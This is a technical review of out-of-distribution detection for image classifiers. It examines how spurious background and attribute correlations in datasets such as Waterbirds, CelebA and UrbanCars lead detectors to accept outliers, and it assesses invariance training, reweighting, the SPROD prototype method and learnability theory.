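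For Waterbirds, this is fairly direct evidence that the classifier uses the background, because a classifier that ignored backgrounds would be unlikely to sort empty scenes this way. It doesn't show that the background outweighs the bird when both are present. An empty scene contains only background, so even a weak dependence on it could determine the label.

The CelebA figure is harder to interpret. Baldness and grey hair both become more common with age, so bald men may resemble the grey-haired class in their faces as well as their gender. Some may also have grey hair at the sides. Either similarity would make the model more likely to label them grey-haired, even if it did not rely on gender.

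Ming and colleagues also plotted the CelebA network's internal features on a two-dimensional map. Bald men fall between the grey-haired and non-grey-haired clusters and partly overlap with both, while house numbers form a separate group. This fits the detection results, since a distance-based score can separate house numbers from the training data more easily than bald men. But men and women are well mixed within each hair-colour cluster, which is a little surprising if gender has a strong influence on the network's output. Such maps distort distances and can hide differences that matter to the classifier, so gender may still have a strong influence.

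### Training the classifier to ignore the environment

If reliance on the environment causes the errors, a training method that discourages that reliance should reduce them. Ming and colleagues tried five such methods in place of ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the training images.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed to find features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GDRO), which Sagawa and colleagues studied on Waterbirds and CelebA, minimises the loss on the worst-performing group of training images. REx penalises differences in loss between environments. DANN and CDANN are designed to remove information about the environment from the network's features.

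IRM and GDRO lowered the energy score's FPR95 on spurious outliers only slightly. On Waterbirds at r = 0.7, it was 74.22% with ordinary training, 72.41% with IRM and 70.79% with GDRO. On CelebA, it was 71.28%, 70.09% and 68.77%, respectively. GDRO did best of the five methods on both tasks, but its improvements of 3.4 and 2.5 points were smaller than the standard deviation between runs. REx did slightly worse than ordinary training on CelebA.

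Ming and colleagues regard these results as support for their paper's theorem that a classifier can meet the formal requirement of invariance and still use environmental features. A more mundane explanation is that the methods, as applied there, never had a proper chance to break the link between environment and class.

Zhang and Ranganath argue for this explanation. In their account, Ming and colleagues treated each background as its own environment, so one contained only water and the other only land. IRM compares a classifier's behaviour across environments, but a rule that labels birds correctly on water does not constrain what the network does with land. For IRM to detect that the background is unreliable, the environments would have to mix water and land in different proportions for each kind of bird.

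Their objection to GDRO is similar. If the groups are "water" and "land", giving more weight to the worse group doesn't change the relation between bird and background within each group. The groups need to be the four combinations of bird and background. Zhang and Ranganath note that a widely used code library forces the two-group version because it requires every class to appear in every environment. Ming and colleagues based most of their training code on that library but describe GDRO with the four combinations as groups, so it isn't certain which version they ran.

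The training settings may also have mattered. Sagawa and colleagues found that GDRO needs strong regularisation, which keeps the network from fitting its training images perfectly. On their version of the CelebA task, which separates blond from dark hair, accuracy in the worst group was 41.1% with both ordinary training and GDRO under standard settings. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, GDRO reached 86.7%. They set this penalty to 0.1 for CelebA and 1.0 for Waterbirds, while the largest value Ming and colleagues tried was 0.05. Sagawa and colleagues saw a similar benefit from stopping training early, and Ming and colleagues trained for only 30 passes through the data, so their networks may have been regularised enough anyway. Accuracy in the worst group would show whether GDRO had worked, but Ming and colleagues report only the average.

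Zhang and Ranganath obtained a clearer improvement with a simpler method. They weighted the training images so that the background no longer predicted the bird. If the two classes were equally common and r were 0.7, a waterbird on water would get a weight of 0.5/0.7, or about 0.7, and a waterbird on land 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7. On Waterbirds at r = 0.7, the weighting raised the energy score's AUROC on spurious outliers from 82.14% to 86.86%. The gain is about twice its standard error, which is modest evidence that part of the error comes from the learned link between background and bird, and that a different way of training can remove that part.

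### Weak points in the design

In all three tasks, the spurious outliers come from the same source as part of the training images, and the non-spurious ones do not. This is clearest in Waterbirds, where the training backgrounds and the spurious test scenes both come from Places. They share subject matter and probably also resolution, compression and photographic style. SVHN, LSUN and iSUN differ from the training images in all these ways. The gap between the error rates on the two kinds of outlier therefore reflects both a familiar environment and a familiar source.

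A better comparison would add two test sets, one of water and land scenes from a different collection and one of indoor scenes from Places. If the detector rejected the indoor scenes as easily as it rejects iSUN, the common source would matter little. Ming and colleagues did not run this comparison.

ColorMNIST has the same weakness in principle, since its spurious outliers are digits from the same handwriting dataset as the training digits, while its non-spurious outliers are photographs. Zhang and Ranganath's coloured-digit task uses a closer match. Its non-spurious outliers are digits in blue, a colour absent from training, and its spurious outliers are new digits in the training colours, red and green. Detection was still generally worse on the spurious outliers across their tasks. So, at least for coloured digits, the difference between the two kinds of test doesn't depend on comparing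 digits with photographs.

The water and land scenes are also limited because they are meant to contain no objects, unlike the picture of a boat on a lake. Results on these scenes can't show whether a boat would make the image easier to reject, because its shape matches no training class, or harder, because the training images also have an object in front of the scenery.

The CelebA test is even narrower. All its spurious outliers are bald men, so it covers only one of the two environments and one way of falling outside the classes. A portrait of a woman whose hair is hidden under a scarf would test the other environment. The bald men also come from the same collection of faces as the training images, whereas the non-spurious sets are supposed to contain no people. The 57-point gap between the two under the energy score could therefore reflect the presence of a face at least as much as the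 person's gender. Separating these effects would require changing the correlation, and the change from 0.8 to 0.7 was too small.

The variation between runs may also be larger than the published standard deviations. Every version of Waterbirds pairs birds with backgrounds at random, and Zhang and Ranganath found that results are sensitive to the pairing. If the four runs at each setting used the same pairing, their standard deviation omits this variation. This is partly why Zhang and Ranganath's absolute figures differ from those of Ming and colleagues, although they found the same general trends. The same concern applies to later methods, such as that of Zohrabi and colleagues, which are still tested on Waterbirds and CelebA.

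Finally, each task has only two classes, so a single environmental cue can predict the label unusually well. At r = 0.9, a classifier that used only the background would label 90% of the birds correctly. With a thousand classes, many would share a background such as grass or water, which could narrow down the label but rarely determine it. Training on such data would therefore push a network more strongly to learn the features of the objects themselves. For this reason, the size of the errors on Waterbirds and CelebA is a poor estimate of their size for an ImageNet classifier, even if the same mechanism causes both.

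## Later experiments that use both kinds of test set

The 2021 results came from one network design and detectors published no later than 2020, so newer methods might have closed the gap in detection between spurious and non-spurious outliers. Two later studies tested both kinds, one by Zhang and Ranganath, who changed how the classifier learns, and one by Zohrabi and colleagues, who changed how the detector measures distance. For the best detectors, the gap has almost disappeared on Waterbirds but remains large on most other data.

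### Training against the environment

Zhang and Ranganath call the environment a nuisance, because it has no bearing on the label. They ran three tasks: red and green digits, Waterbirds, and a CelebA task that separates blond from non-blond hair. Their only non-spurious outliers were the blue digits mentioned earlier and house numbers from SVHN. They did not use Textures, LSUN or iSUN.

These experiments suggest that the two families of score fail for different reasons, each with its own remedy. Output-based scores fail when the classifier's output depends on the background. Feature-based scores fail when the internal features encode the background at all, even if the classifier makes little use of it, because an image of an empty lake then shares many features with the training images.

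For output-based scores the remedy is the reweighting described earlier. For feature-based scores they add a penalty, so that training minimises

L + λ I(e; r(x), y)

where L is the reweighted classification loss, e is the environment, y is the class, r(x) stands for the features in the last layer before the outputs, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The penalty is zero only if the features reveal nothing about the background, even to someone who knows the class.

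The penalty has to be combined with reweighting. In the original data, water is correlated with waterbirds, so removing information about water from the features can also remove information about the bird. Zhang and Ranganath use this to explain why DANN, one of the invariance methods tried in 2021, did not help. DANN removes information about the environment without first breaking the correlation between environment and class.

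Reweighting improved output-based detection of spurious outliers in all three tasks. Combining reweighting with the penalty improved detection with the Mahalanobis score on Waterbirds and on CelebA at a correlation of 0.7, but not reliably on the digits or on CelebA at 0.9. Using each remedy with the other type of score did not help consistently. Detection of non-spurious outliers mostly stayed level or improved.

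On Waterbirds at r = 0.7, reweighting raised the energy score's AUROC on spurious outliers by 4.7 points over ordinary training, while GDRO, the best of the 2021 invariance training methods, raised it by 2.0. Zhang and Ranganath's explanation, that the earlier methods never broke the link between bird and background, is convincing as theory. But the two gains differ by 2.8 points, with a standard error of about 3.9 if the runs are independent, so this comparison alone can't establish that reweighting beats GDRO. The evidence that reweighting works is stronger, because it improved results across three tasks.

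Both remedies require the developer to know or suspect which nuisance matters, but not always to have labels for it. On Waterbirds, using the outer border of each picture as a stand-in for the background worked about as well as using the true background labels. The border would not help if the misleading cue were a person's gender.

### Splitting each class into groups

Zohrabi and colleagues designed their method, SPROD, for cases where nobody knows the spurious feature. It needs only the class labels and a network already trained on other images, which stays fixed. A prototype here is an average of feature vectors that represents a class or part of one. SPROD builds its prototypes in three stages:

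1. It computes the features of every training image, scales each feature vector to length one, and averages the vectors in each class. This gives one prototype per class.
2. It classifies the training images by their nearest prototype. Within each class, it separates the images it got right from those it got wrong, sorts the wrong ones by the class it mistook them for, and averages each group. A waterbird on land that lands nearer the landbird prototype goes into a group of its own.
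3. It reassigns every image to the nearest group prototype within its own class and averages the groups again. This catches unusual images that the second stage happened to classify correctly.

The score S(x) is the negative distance from an image to the nearest of all these prototypes.

A simplified case shows where the benefit may come from. Suppose the features contained one number for the bird and one for the background, with water at +1 and land at −1. If 90% of waterbirds appear on water, the class average has a background value of 0.8. In background value, a waterbird on land is 1.8 away from that average, while an empty lake is only 0.2 away. A perfect split into groups reduces both distances to zero, which brings the waterbird much closer to its nearest prototype but the lake only slightly closer. The lake still differs from its nearest prototype in having no bird. SPROD may therefore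 help mainly by raising the scores of ID images in rare settings, which allows a stricter threshold.

Their ablation on Waterbirds, which tested the method stage by stage, is consistent with this. With no correlation, the first stage's plain class averages already worked well. Raising the correlation to 90% worsened detection at every stage, but least when all three stages were used. A version that formed the groups by ordinary clustering, without using classification errors, did slightly worse when the correlation was strong.

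### How much of the gap remains

Zohrabi and colleagues compared SPROD with 11 other scores on five training sets. The first three are Waterbirds, the blond-hair version of CelebA, and UrbanCars, which contains city and country cars. The fourth is Animals MetaCoCo, which they assembled themselves and which has 26 kinds of animal photographed in eight kinds of surroundings. The fifth is a group of 100 ImageNet classes with known misleading cues. The non-spurious outliers are SVHN, LSUN (resize) and iSUN for all five training sets.

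The table shows FPR95 in per cent for seven of the scores, all computed on a fixed ResNet-50. KNN uses the distance to the nearest training images, ViM combines features with logits, and SHE compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class. The last five columns break down the spurious average.

| Score | Non-spurious, average | Spurious, average | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Animals | ImageNet |
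|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPROD | 0.0 | 49.1 | 4.7 | 93.7 | 19.0 | 70.1 | 58.0 |
| KNN | 0.1 | 58.4 | 4.8 | 94.4 | 42.5 | 79.9 | 70.4 |
| ViM | 0.4 | 78.5 | 61.4 | 96.2 | 69.0 | 86.6 | 79.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 2.5 | 73.5 | 49.2 | 96.0 | 39.0 | 93.0 | 90.5 |
| SHE | 13.1 | 70.5 | 33.2 | 96.4 | 76.5 | 93.9 | 52.6 |
| Energy | 56.6 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 84.8 | 76.3 |
| MSP | 67.6 | 88.4 | 87.9 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 83.8 | 74.1 |

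SPROD has the lowest average error on spurious outliers, but it still accepts about half of them, compared with almost none of the non-spurious ones. The usual sets also no longer separate the leading methods. SPROD, KNN and ViM are within half a point of each other on SVHN, LSUN and iSUN, but almost 30 points apart on the spurious sets.

On two of the training sets, a developer who relied on the usual non-spurious test would choose the detector that does worse on spurious outliers. With the animals, replacing MSP with the Mahalanobis score cuts the non-spurious error from 46.1% to 0.7% but raises the spurious error from 83.8% to 93.0%. With the ImageNet classes, the same change lowers the non-spurious error from 34.8% to 11.9% but raises the spurious error from 74.1% to 90.5%. In 2021 the Mahalanobis score had beaten MSP on spurious outliers in all three tasks, each with only two classes,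 but that advantage evidently doesn't extend to every problem with many classes.

Non-spurious test sets are still informative when a detector does badly on them. For UrbanCars, MSP accepts 95.6% of the non-spurious outliers and 97.3% of the spurious ones, so the usual non-spurious test is enough to show that the detector is useless.

Waterbirds is the exception to the general pattern. SPROD and KNN both accept fewer than 5% of the empty scenes, even though 90% of the training birds appear on their usual background. The empty scenes and the training backgrounds both come from Places, so a shared source alone does not make a detector fail. But the network in these experiments was not trained on Waterbirds. When Zohrabi and colleagues fine-tuned it on the bird pictures, which is closer to what Ming and colleagues did, detection generally got worse, especially with the feature-based scores.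 The 4.7% therefore applies to a detector built on fixed features and is no reason to expect the same from a network trained on the correlated images.

Better networks lower SPROD's error on some test sets but not others. Across ten networks, its average error on the spurious sets ranges from 55.1% with DeiT-B, a transformer, to 35.2% with ConvNeXt-B, a more recent convolutional design. On the set of bald men, the error is at least 91.8% with every network. The non-spurious results cover only ResNet-50, but its error there is already zero, so the other networks could hardly have improved on it.

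SPROD's lead over other methods is also uneven. On the ImageNet cues, SPROD has the highest AUROC by a tenth of a point, but SHE, ReAct and GradNorm all have a lower FPR95. On the animals, SPROD leads KNN by 9.8 points, but the paper gives the variation in SPROD's figure as 12.0 points in one table and 1.2 in another. If 12.0 is correct, the lead is smaller than the variation.

### Two misleading cues at once

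In UrbanCars, the background and a second object both correlate with the type of car. Each image shows a car pasted onto a city or country scene from Places, with another object typical of the city or the country to the right of the car. Each cue matches the car in 95% of the training images. Of 3,996 country cars, 3,606 have two country cues, 380 have one country cue and one city cue, and 10 have two city cues.

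Zohrabi and colleagues built two spurious test sets, one with the background alone and one with the background and the extra object but no car. They report the second in their main results because it was harder. SPROD accepts 19.0% of its pictures, compared with 39.0% for the Mahalanobis score and 42.5% for KNN. MSP has an AUROC of 38.5%, which means it usually gives a scene without a car a higher score than a picture of a car.

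With two classes, SPROD can have at most two prototypes per class, but the two cues divide each class into four groups, so it can't represent every group separately. It still accepts only 0.5% of the carless scenes when it uses ConvNeXt-B features, so on this test good features seem to matter more than having a separate prototype for each group.

### Models trained on images and text

CLIP, a model trained to match photographs with their captions, allows a different kind of detector. The user describes each training class in words, and the detector scores an image by how well it matches one of the descriptions. This is called zero-shot detection because it needs no training on the task's own images. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming et al., 2022) introduced a widely used version, Maximum Concept Matching (MCM).

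Zohrabi and colleagues collected published results for such detectors on the Waterbirds spurious set. MCM has an FPR95 of 5.87%. CMA, a later method that adds neutral descriptions to compete with the class names, has 3.22%, and SPROD with CLIP's image features has 2.94%. SPROD and CMA have the same AUROC in their table, 99.01%, but in the text they give a lower AUROC for CMA and claim that SPROD outperforms it.

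These errors are far below those of 2021, but the experiments test something different. A zero-shot detector has never seen the training set in which water goes with waterbirds, so it has had no chance to learn that link. The experiment shows that CLIP can tell an empty lake from a bird, but as Zohrabi and colleagues point out, it doesn't fully capture the problem. The results are also uncertain, because two other papers report an FPR95 of 14.45% and 25.66% for MCM on nominally the same test. Differences in the images or the wording of the descriptions could explain this.

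CLIP may still rely on backgrounds when a bird is present, even though its error on empty scenes is low. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, had several large models classify the Waterbirds test images without training on the dataset. CLIP's accuracy was 60.0% overall and 31.5% on the worst combination of bird and background. Qwen3-VL, a newer model that can follow written instructions, reached 86.5% and 70.6% when told to disregard the background. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the dataset reached 93.6% and 74.9%. Some of CLIP's errors may come from an unfamiliar label such as "landbird", so the figures do not isolate the effect of the background, but they do make it unsafe to infer from the detection results that there is no such effect.

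Few recent detector papers report both spurious and non-spurious scores. Zohrabi and colleagues' review of work on spurious outliers lists twelve methods that followed the original study, at least five of which were not designed for the problem and tested it only in passing. The three 2026 detector papers discussed earlier use the standard outlier collections. The evidence on whether the gap persists with newer detectors therefore comes largely from one study, by researchers who were also promoting their own method.

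### What different spurious sets contain

The same detector's results range from 4.7% on Waterbirds to 93.7% on CelebA, partly because researchers built the outliers differently. All the sets below meet the definition of spurious, but they differ in what a detector has to detect.

| Construction | Examples | What sets the outlier apart |
|---|---|---|
| Empty background | Water and land scenes; city and country scenes without cars | There is no main object |
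| Background with a familiar companion | UrbanCars scenes with the extra object but no car | One of two expected objects is missing |
| New object in familiar surroundings | Unseen digits in training colours; held-out animals | The object belongs to another class |
| Missing attribute | Bald men in a hair-colour task | One detail of an otherwise ordinary portrait |
| Misleading cue alone | A bird feeder without a hummingbird | The class usually seen with the cue is absent |

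Empty scenes are probably the easiest of these for a good feature extractor, since the whole foreground is missing. The animals are more like the boat on the lake. In each round, Zohrabi and colleagues held out two of the 26 kinds of animal and trained on the rest, so the outliers appear against grass, snow or water backgrounds that the detector saw in training. But a held-out wolf also resembles the dogs and foxes in the training set. The 70.1% error therefore reflects both the familiar backgrounds and the similarity between animals, and only a test with the same animals in unfamiliar surroundings could separate the two effects.

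The classes in the blond-hair task are "blond" and "not blond". A bald man is literally not blond, so a detector that accepts him as a member of the second class has arguably made no mistake. Zohrabi and colleagues also note that CelebA's labels are unreliable. Every method fails almost completely on the bald men, but this may be due as much to the choice of classes as to the detectors. Without CelebA, SPROD's average spurious error would be 38.0% instead of 49.1%.

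The ImageNet cues have the opposite problem, because their collectors selected pictures that classifiers consistently mislabel. A high error on these pictures shows that known spurious cues can still mislead a detector, but it overstates how often the detector would fail on ordinary pictures of bird feeders.

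## Why a detector can pass one kind of test and fail the other

The error rate on a test set estimates a detector's error on other images of the same kind. If a detector rejects all of 10,000 images of house numbers, its true error on house numbers is very probably below 0.03%, but its error on images of boats could still be high. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) makes the same point about classifiers, whose measured error no longer predicts their performance when the inputs come from a different distribution.

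Because developers set the threshold on ID images alone, the error rates on different kinds of outlier combine as a weighted average. If a share w of the outliers a system meets are spurious, then

overall FPR95 = w × FPR95(spurious) + (1 − w) × FPR95(non-spurious)

The Mahalanobis detector that Ming and colleagues ran on Waterbirds accepted 0.80% of the non-spurious outliers and 69.35% of the spurious ones. If three outliers in ten were spurious, it would accept 21.4% overall. A developer who knew that mix but had only the 0.80% result could narrow the overall rate only to between 0.6% and 30.6%.

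### A detector that uses only the background

A detector for the bird classifier could mask out the main object and score the rest of the picture by how closely it resembles the training backgrounds. If the non-spurious test images contain no water or land, this detector would reject all of them, with an FPR95 of 0% and an AUROC of 100%. If the outliers were instead boats and cars on the same mix of lakes and fields as the birds, they would get the same distribution of scores as the bird pictures, so FPR95 would be 95% and AUROC would be 50%.

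A detector that uses only the object would also get a perfect result on the non-spurious images, and it would reject the boats and cars as well. The non-spurious test can't distinguish these two detectors because its images differ from the training data in both object and background, and either difference is enough for a rejection. A boat on a lake differs from the training data only in the object.

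Real detectors fall somewhere between these extremes. The Mahalanobis results on Waterbirds are consistent with heavy dependence on the background, but they could also be partly due to the training backgrounds and the empty scenes coming from the same source.

### How training can favour a shortcut

Nobody would build a background-only detector on purpose. Ming and colleagues' theory describes how a classifier can come to behave partly like one, even when its training is supposed to prevent this. They consider two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, with η the probability of class 1, and assume that both sets of features follow Gaussian distributions:

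z_inv ~ N(y·μ_inv, σ_inv² I)

z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e² I)

μ_inv and σ_inv are the same in every environment, while μ_e and σ_e vary. Since the mean of z_e changes sign with the class, the background helps predict the class within every environment. An environment in this model is therefore more like a photo collection from one region, where waterbirds mostly appear on water, than like "water" or "land" in the Waterbirds experiments.

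For Gaussian features with mean ±μ and covariance Σ, the best linear classifier has weights 2Σ⁻¹μ (their Lemma 1). So within one environment, the classifier uses any background feature that differs between the classes. Invariance methods such as IRM are meant to remove this reliance by requiring one final classifier to be optimal in every environment.

Lemma 2 shows that a classifier can satisfy this requirement and still use the background. Let E be the number of training environments and d_e the number of background features. If E ≤ d_e and the means μ_e are linearly independent, there is a direction p of length one and a positive number β such that

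p·μ_e / σ_e² = β in every training environment.

Finding p means solving E linear equations in at least E unknowns. The best weight on the combined feature p·z_e is then 2β everywhere, so the classifier can use this shortcut without violating the requirement.

Suppose a dataset has two environments and two background features, with σ_e = 1.5 in both environments. For class 1, the features average (3.75, 0) in one environment and (0.75, 2.25) in the other. Neither feature has the same optimal weight in both environments. But 0.6 times the first feature plus 0.8 times the second averages 2.25 in both, so β = 2.25/1.5² = 1 in both.

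The lemma adapts a result that Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They also showed that in the linear case, under mild conditions, an invariant classifier can't use the background if the number of environments (E) is greater than the number of environmental features (d_e). Waterbirds has only two environments, and a photographic background surely has more than two relevant features, so this guarantee doesn't seem to apply.

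More training environments give less protection when features combine non-linearly. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that matches the ideal invariant one on nearly all the training data but uses the background in environments sufficiently unlike the training ones. They proved that this predictor nearly satisfies the IRM objective, but not that training would find it.

### From the shortcut to a confident mistake

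Theorem 1 applies the shortcut to an outlier. Its foreign object has features z_out perpendicular to μ_inv, so the object counts neither for nor against either class. The classifier's probability for class 1 then depends only on the background:

P(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), where L = 2β p·z_e + log(η/(1 − η))

L is the log-odds of class 1. Some value of p·z_e produces any given confidence between 0 and 1. With η = 0.5 and β = 1, a confidence of 99% requires p·z_e = log(99)/2, or about 2.30. In the two-environment example, p·z_e averages 2.25 for class 1, with a standard deviation of 1.5, so nearly half of the ordinary class-1 backgrounds would produce at least that confidence.

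The theorem gives no error rates, but we can calculate some by extending the example. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from Ming and colleagues. If |μ_inv|/σ_inv = 1, the bird in a class-1 image adds 2 to the log-odds on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the background adds 4.5, with a standard deviation of 3. The total has a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of √(4 + 9), or about 3.6. For a class −1 image, the mean is −6.5 and the standard deviation is the same.

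With two classes, MSP rises with the absolute value of L, so a threshold on one is equivalent to a threshold on the other. Accepting 95% of ID images requires a threshold of about 1.11 on |L|, or an MSP of 75%. The table shows the share of outliers that this detector accepts, assuming the foreign object contributes nothing.

| Background of the outlier | Log-odds: mean | Log-odds: standard deviation | Accepted |
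|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of class 1 in training | 4.5 | 3 | 90% |
| Unfamiliar, no signal along p | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Unfamiliar, slight variation along p | 0 | 1 | 27% |
| Unfamiliar, as much variation along p as in training | 0 | 3 | 71% |

The first two rows show the same pattern as the experiments, but more extreme. AUROC is about 67% on the spurious outliers, so the detector ranks images somewhat better than chance, but it still accepts nine-tenths of those outliers.

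Classification accuracy does not reveal the classifier's reliance on the background. The classifier labels 96.4% of ID images correctly using both the bird and the background shortcut, 93.3% using the shortcut alone and 84.1% using the bird alone. Ming and colleagues' Lemma 3, also from Rosenfeld and colleagues, shows that with balanced classes, the shortcut alone classifies more accurately than the invariant features in any environment where βσ_e is greater than |μ_inv|/σ_inv. Here the values are 1.5 and 1. Removing the shortcut would reduce accuracy by 12 percentage points, so ordinary training favors keeping it.

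### What the theorem leaves unexplained

Theorem 1 proves that confident outliers exist. This is a weak conclusion, because if a classifier gives any weight to a feature, a large enough value of that feature will produce any level of confidence. The argument also doesn't require a familiar background, so a non-spurious outlier with a large value of p·z_e would get the same high confidence. The theorem therefore explains the gap between the two kinds of test only if unfamiliar backgrounds have little signal along p. The last two rows of the table show how quickly the advantage shrinks when they have some.

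Classifiers sometimes give confident labels to non-spurious outliers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested ImageNet classifiers on the "striped" category of Textures. Output-based detectors did about as well as guessing, because the classifiers were as certain about the stripes as about in-distribution images. They object more generally that these detectors' scores measure uncertainty about which training label fits, while the task is to decide whether any training label fits.

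Ignoring the background doesn't by itself make MSP a good detector, because the result also depends on what is assumed about the foreign object. Ming and colleagues remark that z_out need not be perpendicular to μ_inv, as long as it is random and independent of the label. But the trained classifier applies the same weights to every image, so an object with a component along μ_inv will change the log-odds. Suppose the classifier in the example used only the bird features, as the ideal invariant classifier does, and foreign objects varied along μ_inv around zero as much as the birds of one class vary around their mean. MSP would then accept 92% of the foreign objects. If the bird features were three times as informative, it would still accept 18%.

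The theory also doesn't explain the errors that occur without a spurious correlation. At r = 0.5 in Waterbirds, β would be zero and the classifier would have no shortcut to use, yet the energy score still accepted most of the empty scenes. A theorem about probabilities also doesn't determine the energy score, because adding the same number to both logits changes the energy but not the probabilities.

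Theorem 1 also does not explain why the error on non-spurious outliers rises with the correlation. One untested explanation is that the correlation lowers the threshold, and *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) offers a mechanism for this. It treats an image as a set of components, each present with some probability. If components such as bird and water tend to appear together in ID images, the ID scores spread out more, which would lower the threshold.

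To illustrate how strong this effect could be, suppose ID scores average 6 and outlier scores average 0, both Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2. The threshold is then 2.7, and the detector accepts 9% of the outliers. If the standard deviation of the ID scores grows to 3, the threshold falls to 1.1 and the detector accepts 30%, although the outliers' scores haven't changed.

### Whether feature-based detectors escape

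The theorem concerns the classifier's confidence, so it doesn't prove that feature-based detectors must fail. Suppose a boat's features lie five standard deviations from the birds' in a direction perpendicular to μ_inv. The classifier gives that direction no weight, so its confidence doesn't change. A Mahalanobis detector would add 25 to the squared distance for this difference. With three features, the 95% threshold on the squared distance is about 8, so the detector would reject every such boat, whatever the background.

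This works only if the network has learned a feature that separates boats from birds, and training on birds alone does little to produce one. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 and used dogs as outliers. Dogs and cats overlapped in the network's features, and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 53.7%.

They also estimated how much of the error comes from missing information. For several ImageNet networks, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID images and outliers, which a real detector can't do because it has no outliers to learn from. They treat the remaining error as irreducible for any feature-based method. On ImageNet-OOD, a difficult near-OOD set for ImageNet classifiers, that error was over 5% even with a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data. "Irreducible" is a little strong, since a non-linear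 classifier might separate more of the images.

Useful features help a Mahalanobis detector only if the distance gives them enough weight. When Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that best suited each outlier set, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC improved by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions differed between sets. With one vision transformer, directions that improved detection of ImageNet-OOD made detection of Textures and iNaturalist significantly worse. A good Mahalanobis result on Textures may therefore be due to how well the distance suits that particular set.

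These tests are difficult more because of the objects than because of shared backgrounds, so they don't measure the spurious gap directly. They do suggest that a detector's success depends on the particular network and outliers. Zohrabi and colleagues obtained low error on Waterbirds with a feature-based score, which is consistent with this because their features came from a network trained on other images.

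### Whether one detector could handle every outlier

Results in learning theory limit how much a better score can help. Fang, Li and colleagues studied the general problem in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and developed the analysis further in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

They call a pairing of an in-distribution with an outlier distribution a domain. An algorithm A sees n training images S, all of them ID. The risk R is its average loss on a mixture of ID images and outliers, including the loss from misclassifying ID images. Detection is learnable for a collection of domains if one algorithm satisfies

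E[R(A(S))] − min R ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0 as n grows,

in every domain in the collection. Here min R is the lowest risk that any available classifier can achieve. The requirement is demanding because the same training images can be compatible with many outlier distributions, and the algorithm never sees which one it will face.

Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can meet this requirement across all domains, because ID images and outliers may overlap. Even without overlap, the requirement sometimes can't be met. They conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector. But they find that detection is learnable for images when the outliers clearly differ from the ID images in both meaning and style, which nearly describes the standard non-spurious sets.

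*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability by letting the number of training images needed depend on the domain. Detection is still unlearnable across the full set of domains in which the only requirement is that ID images and outliers don't overlap, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Outliers in these domains can lie arbitrarily close to the ID data, so no finite sample is enough to locate the boundary.

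The problem becomes learnable if a known minimum distance separates outliers from ID data. The detector can then accept any input within that distance of a training image. No outlier can be that close, and with enough training images the accepted region covers almost all the ID data. In high dimensions, however, this can require an impractically large number of training images.

This helps explain why house numbers are easy to reject and a boat on a lake is not. A photograph of a duck and one of a boat in the same place might differ in only a small part of the picture, so their distance in pixel space could be too small for the guarantee to apply. The boat may still be detectable. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is learnable without a minimum distance if the ID and outlier distributions don't overlap and either the ID distributions or the outlier distributions have sufficiently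 smooth densities. The impossibility results are about a single algorithm that has to work on every domain in a large collection, so they don't rule out a good detector for birds and boats in particular. Distance also depends on the representation. In a feature space that encodes the object but not the lake, the duck and the boat could be far enough apart for the simple distance rule to work.

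## What simple image statistics can detect

A background-only detector must still distinguish an object from its surroundings. A cruder detector could ignore a picture's content and score only its pixel values or roughness. On some of the standard test sets for CIFAR-10 classifiers, these cruder detectors do as well as trained networks or better, partly because of a fault in the released image files.

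### A detector based on pixel values

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argued that low-level statistics are enough to separate CIFAR-10 from images of scenes or house numbers. To illustrate this, they fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to CIFAR-10 pixel values, one colour channel at a time, and scored each test image by its likelihood under that mixture. The model has no representation of objects and uses no class labels.

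They reported average precision, with outliers as the positive class. To compute it, we rank the test images from most to least anomalous and work down the list. At each outlier, we note what share of the images so far are outliers, and then average these shares over all the outliers:

average precision = Σₖ Pₖ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁)

Here Pₖ is the share of outliers among the images above the k-th threshold, and Rₖ is the share of all outliers found above that threshold. A perfect detector scores 100%. With a random ranking, Pₖ stays close to the overall share of outliers in the test, so the chance score depends on the mix of images, unlike with AUROC.

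| Outliers | Number of outliers and ID images | Chance | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, shrunk | 10,000 and 10,000 | 50% | 99.77% |
| iSUN, shrunk | 8,925 and 10,000 | 47% | 99.21% |
| TinyImageNet, shrunk | 10,000 and 10,000 | 50% | 99.03% |
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 10,000 and 10,000 | 50% | 96.84% |
| LSUN, cropped | 10,000 and 10,000 | 50% | 58.06% |
| One held-out CIFAR-10 class | 1,000 and 9,000 | 10% | 11.17% |

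The image counts and chance levels are based on the assumption that Ahmed and Courville used the whole CIFAR-10 test set and every image in each outlier set. The figure in the last row is an average over the ten classes, each used in turn as the outlier.

The two lowest figures are both close to chance, although they look very different. The pixel model can barely detect a new kind of object when the pictures come from the same source. A trained network does better on this test. Ahmed and Courville got an average precision of 34.92% with MSP, although it fell to 14.13% when cars were the held-out class. MSP must therefore use information that the pixel model misses.

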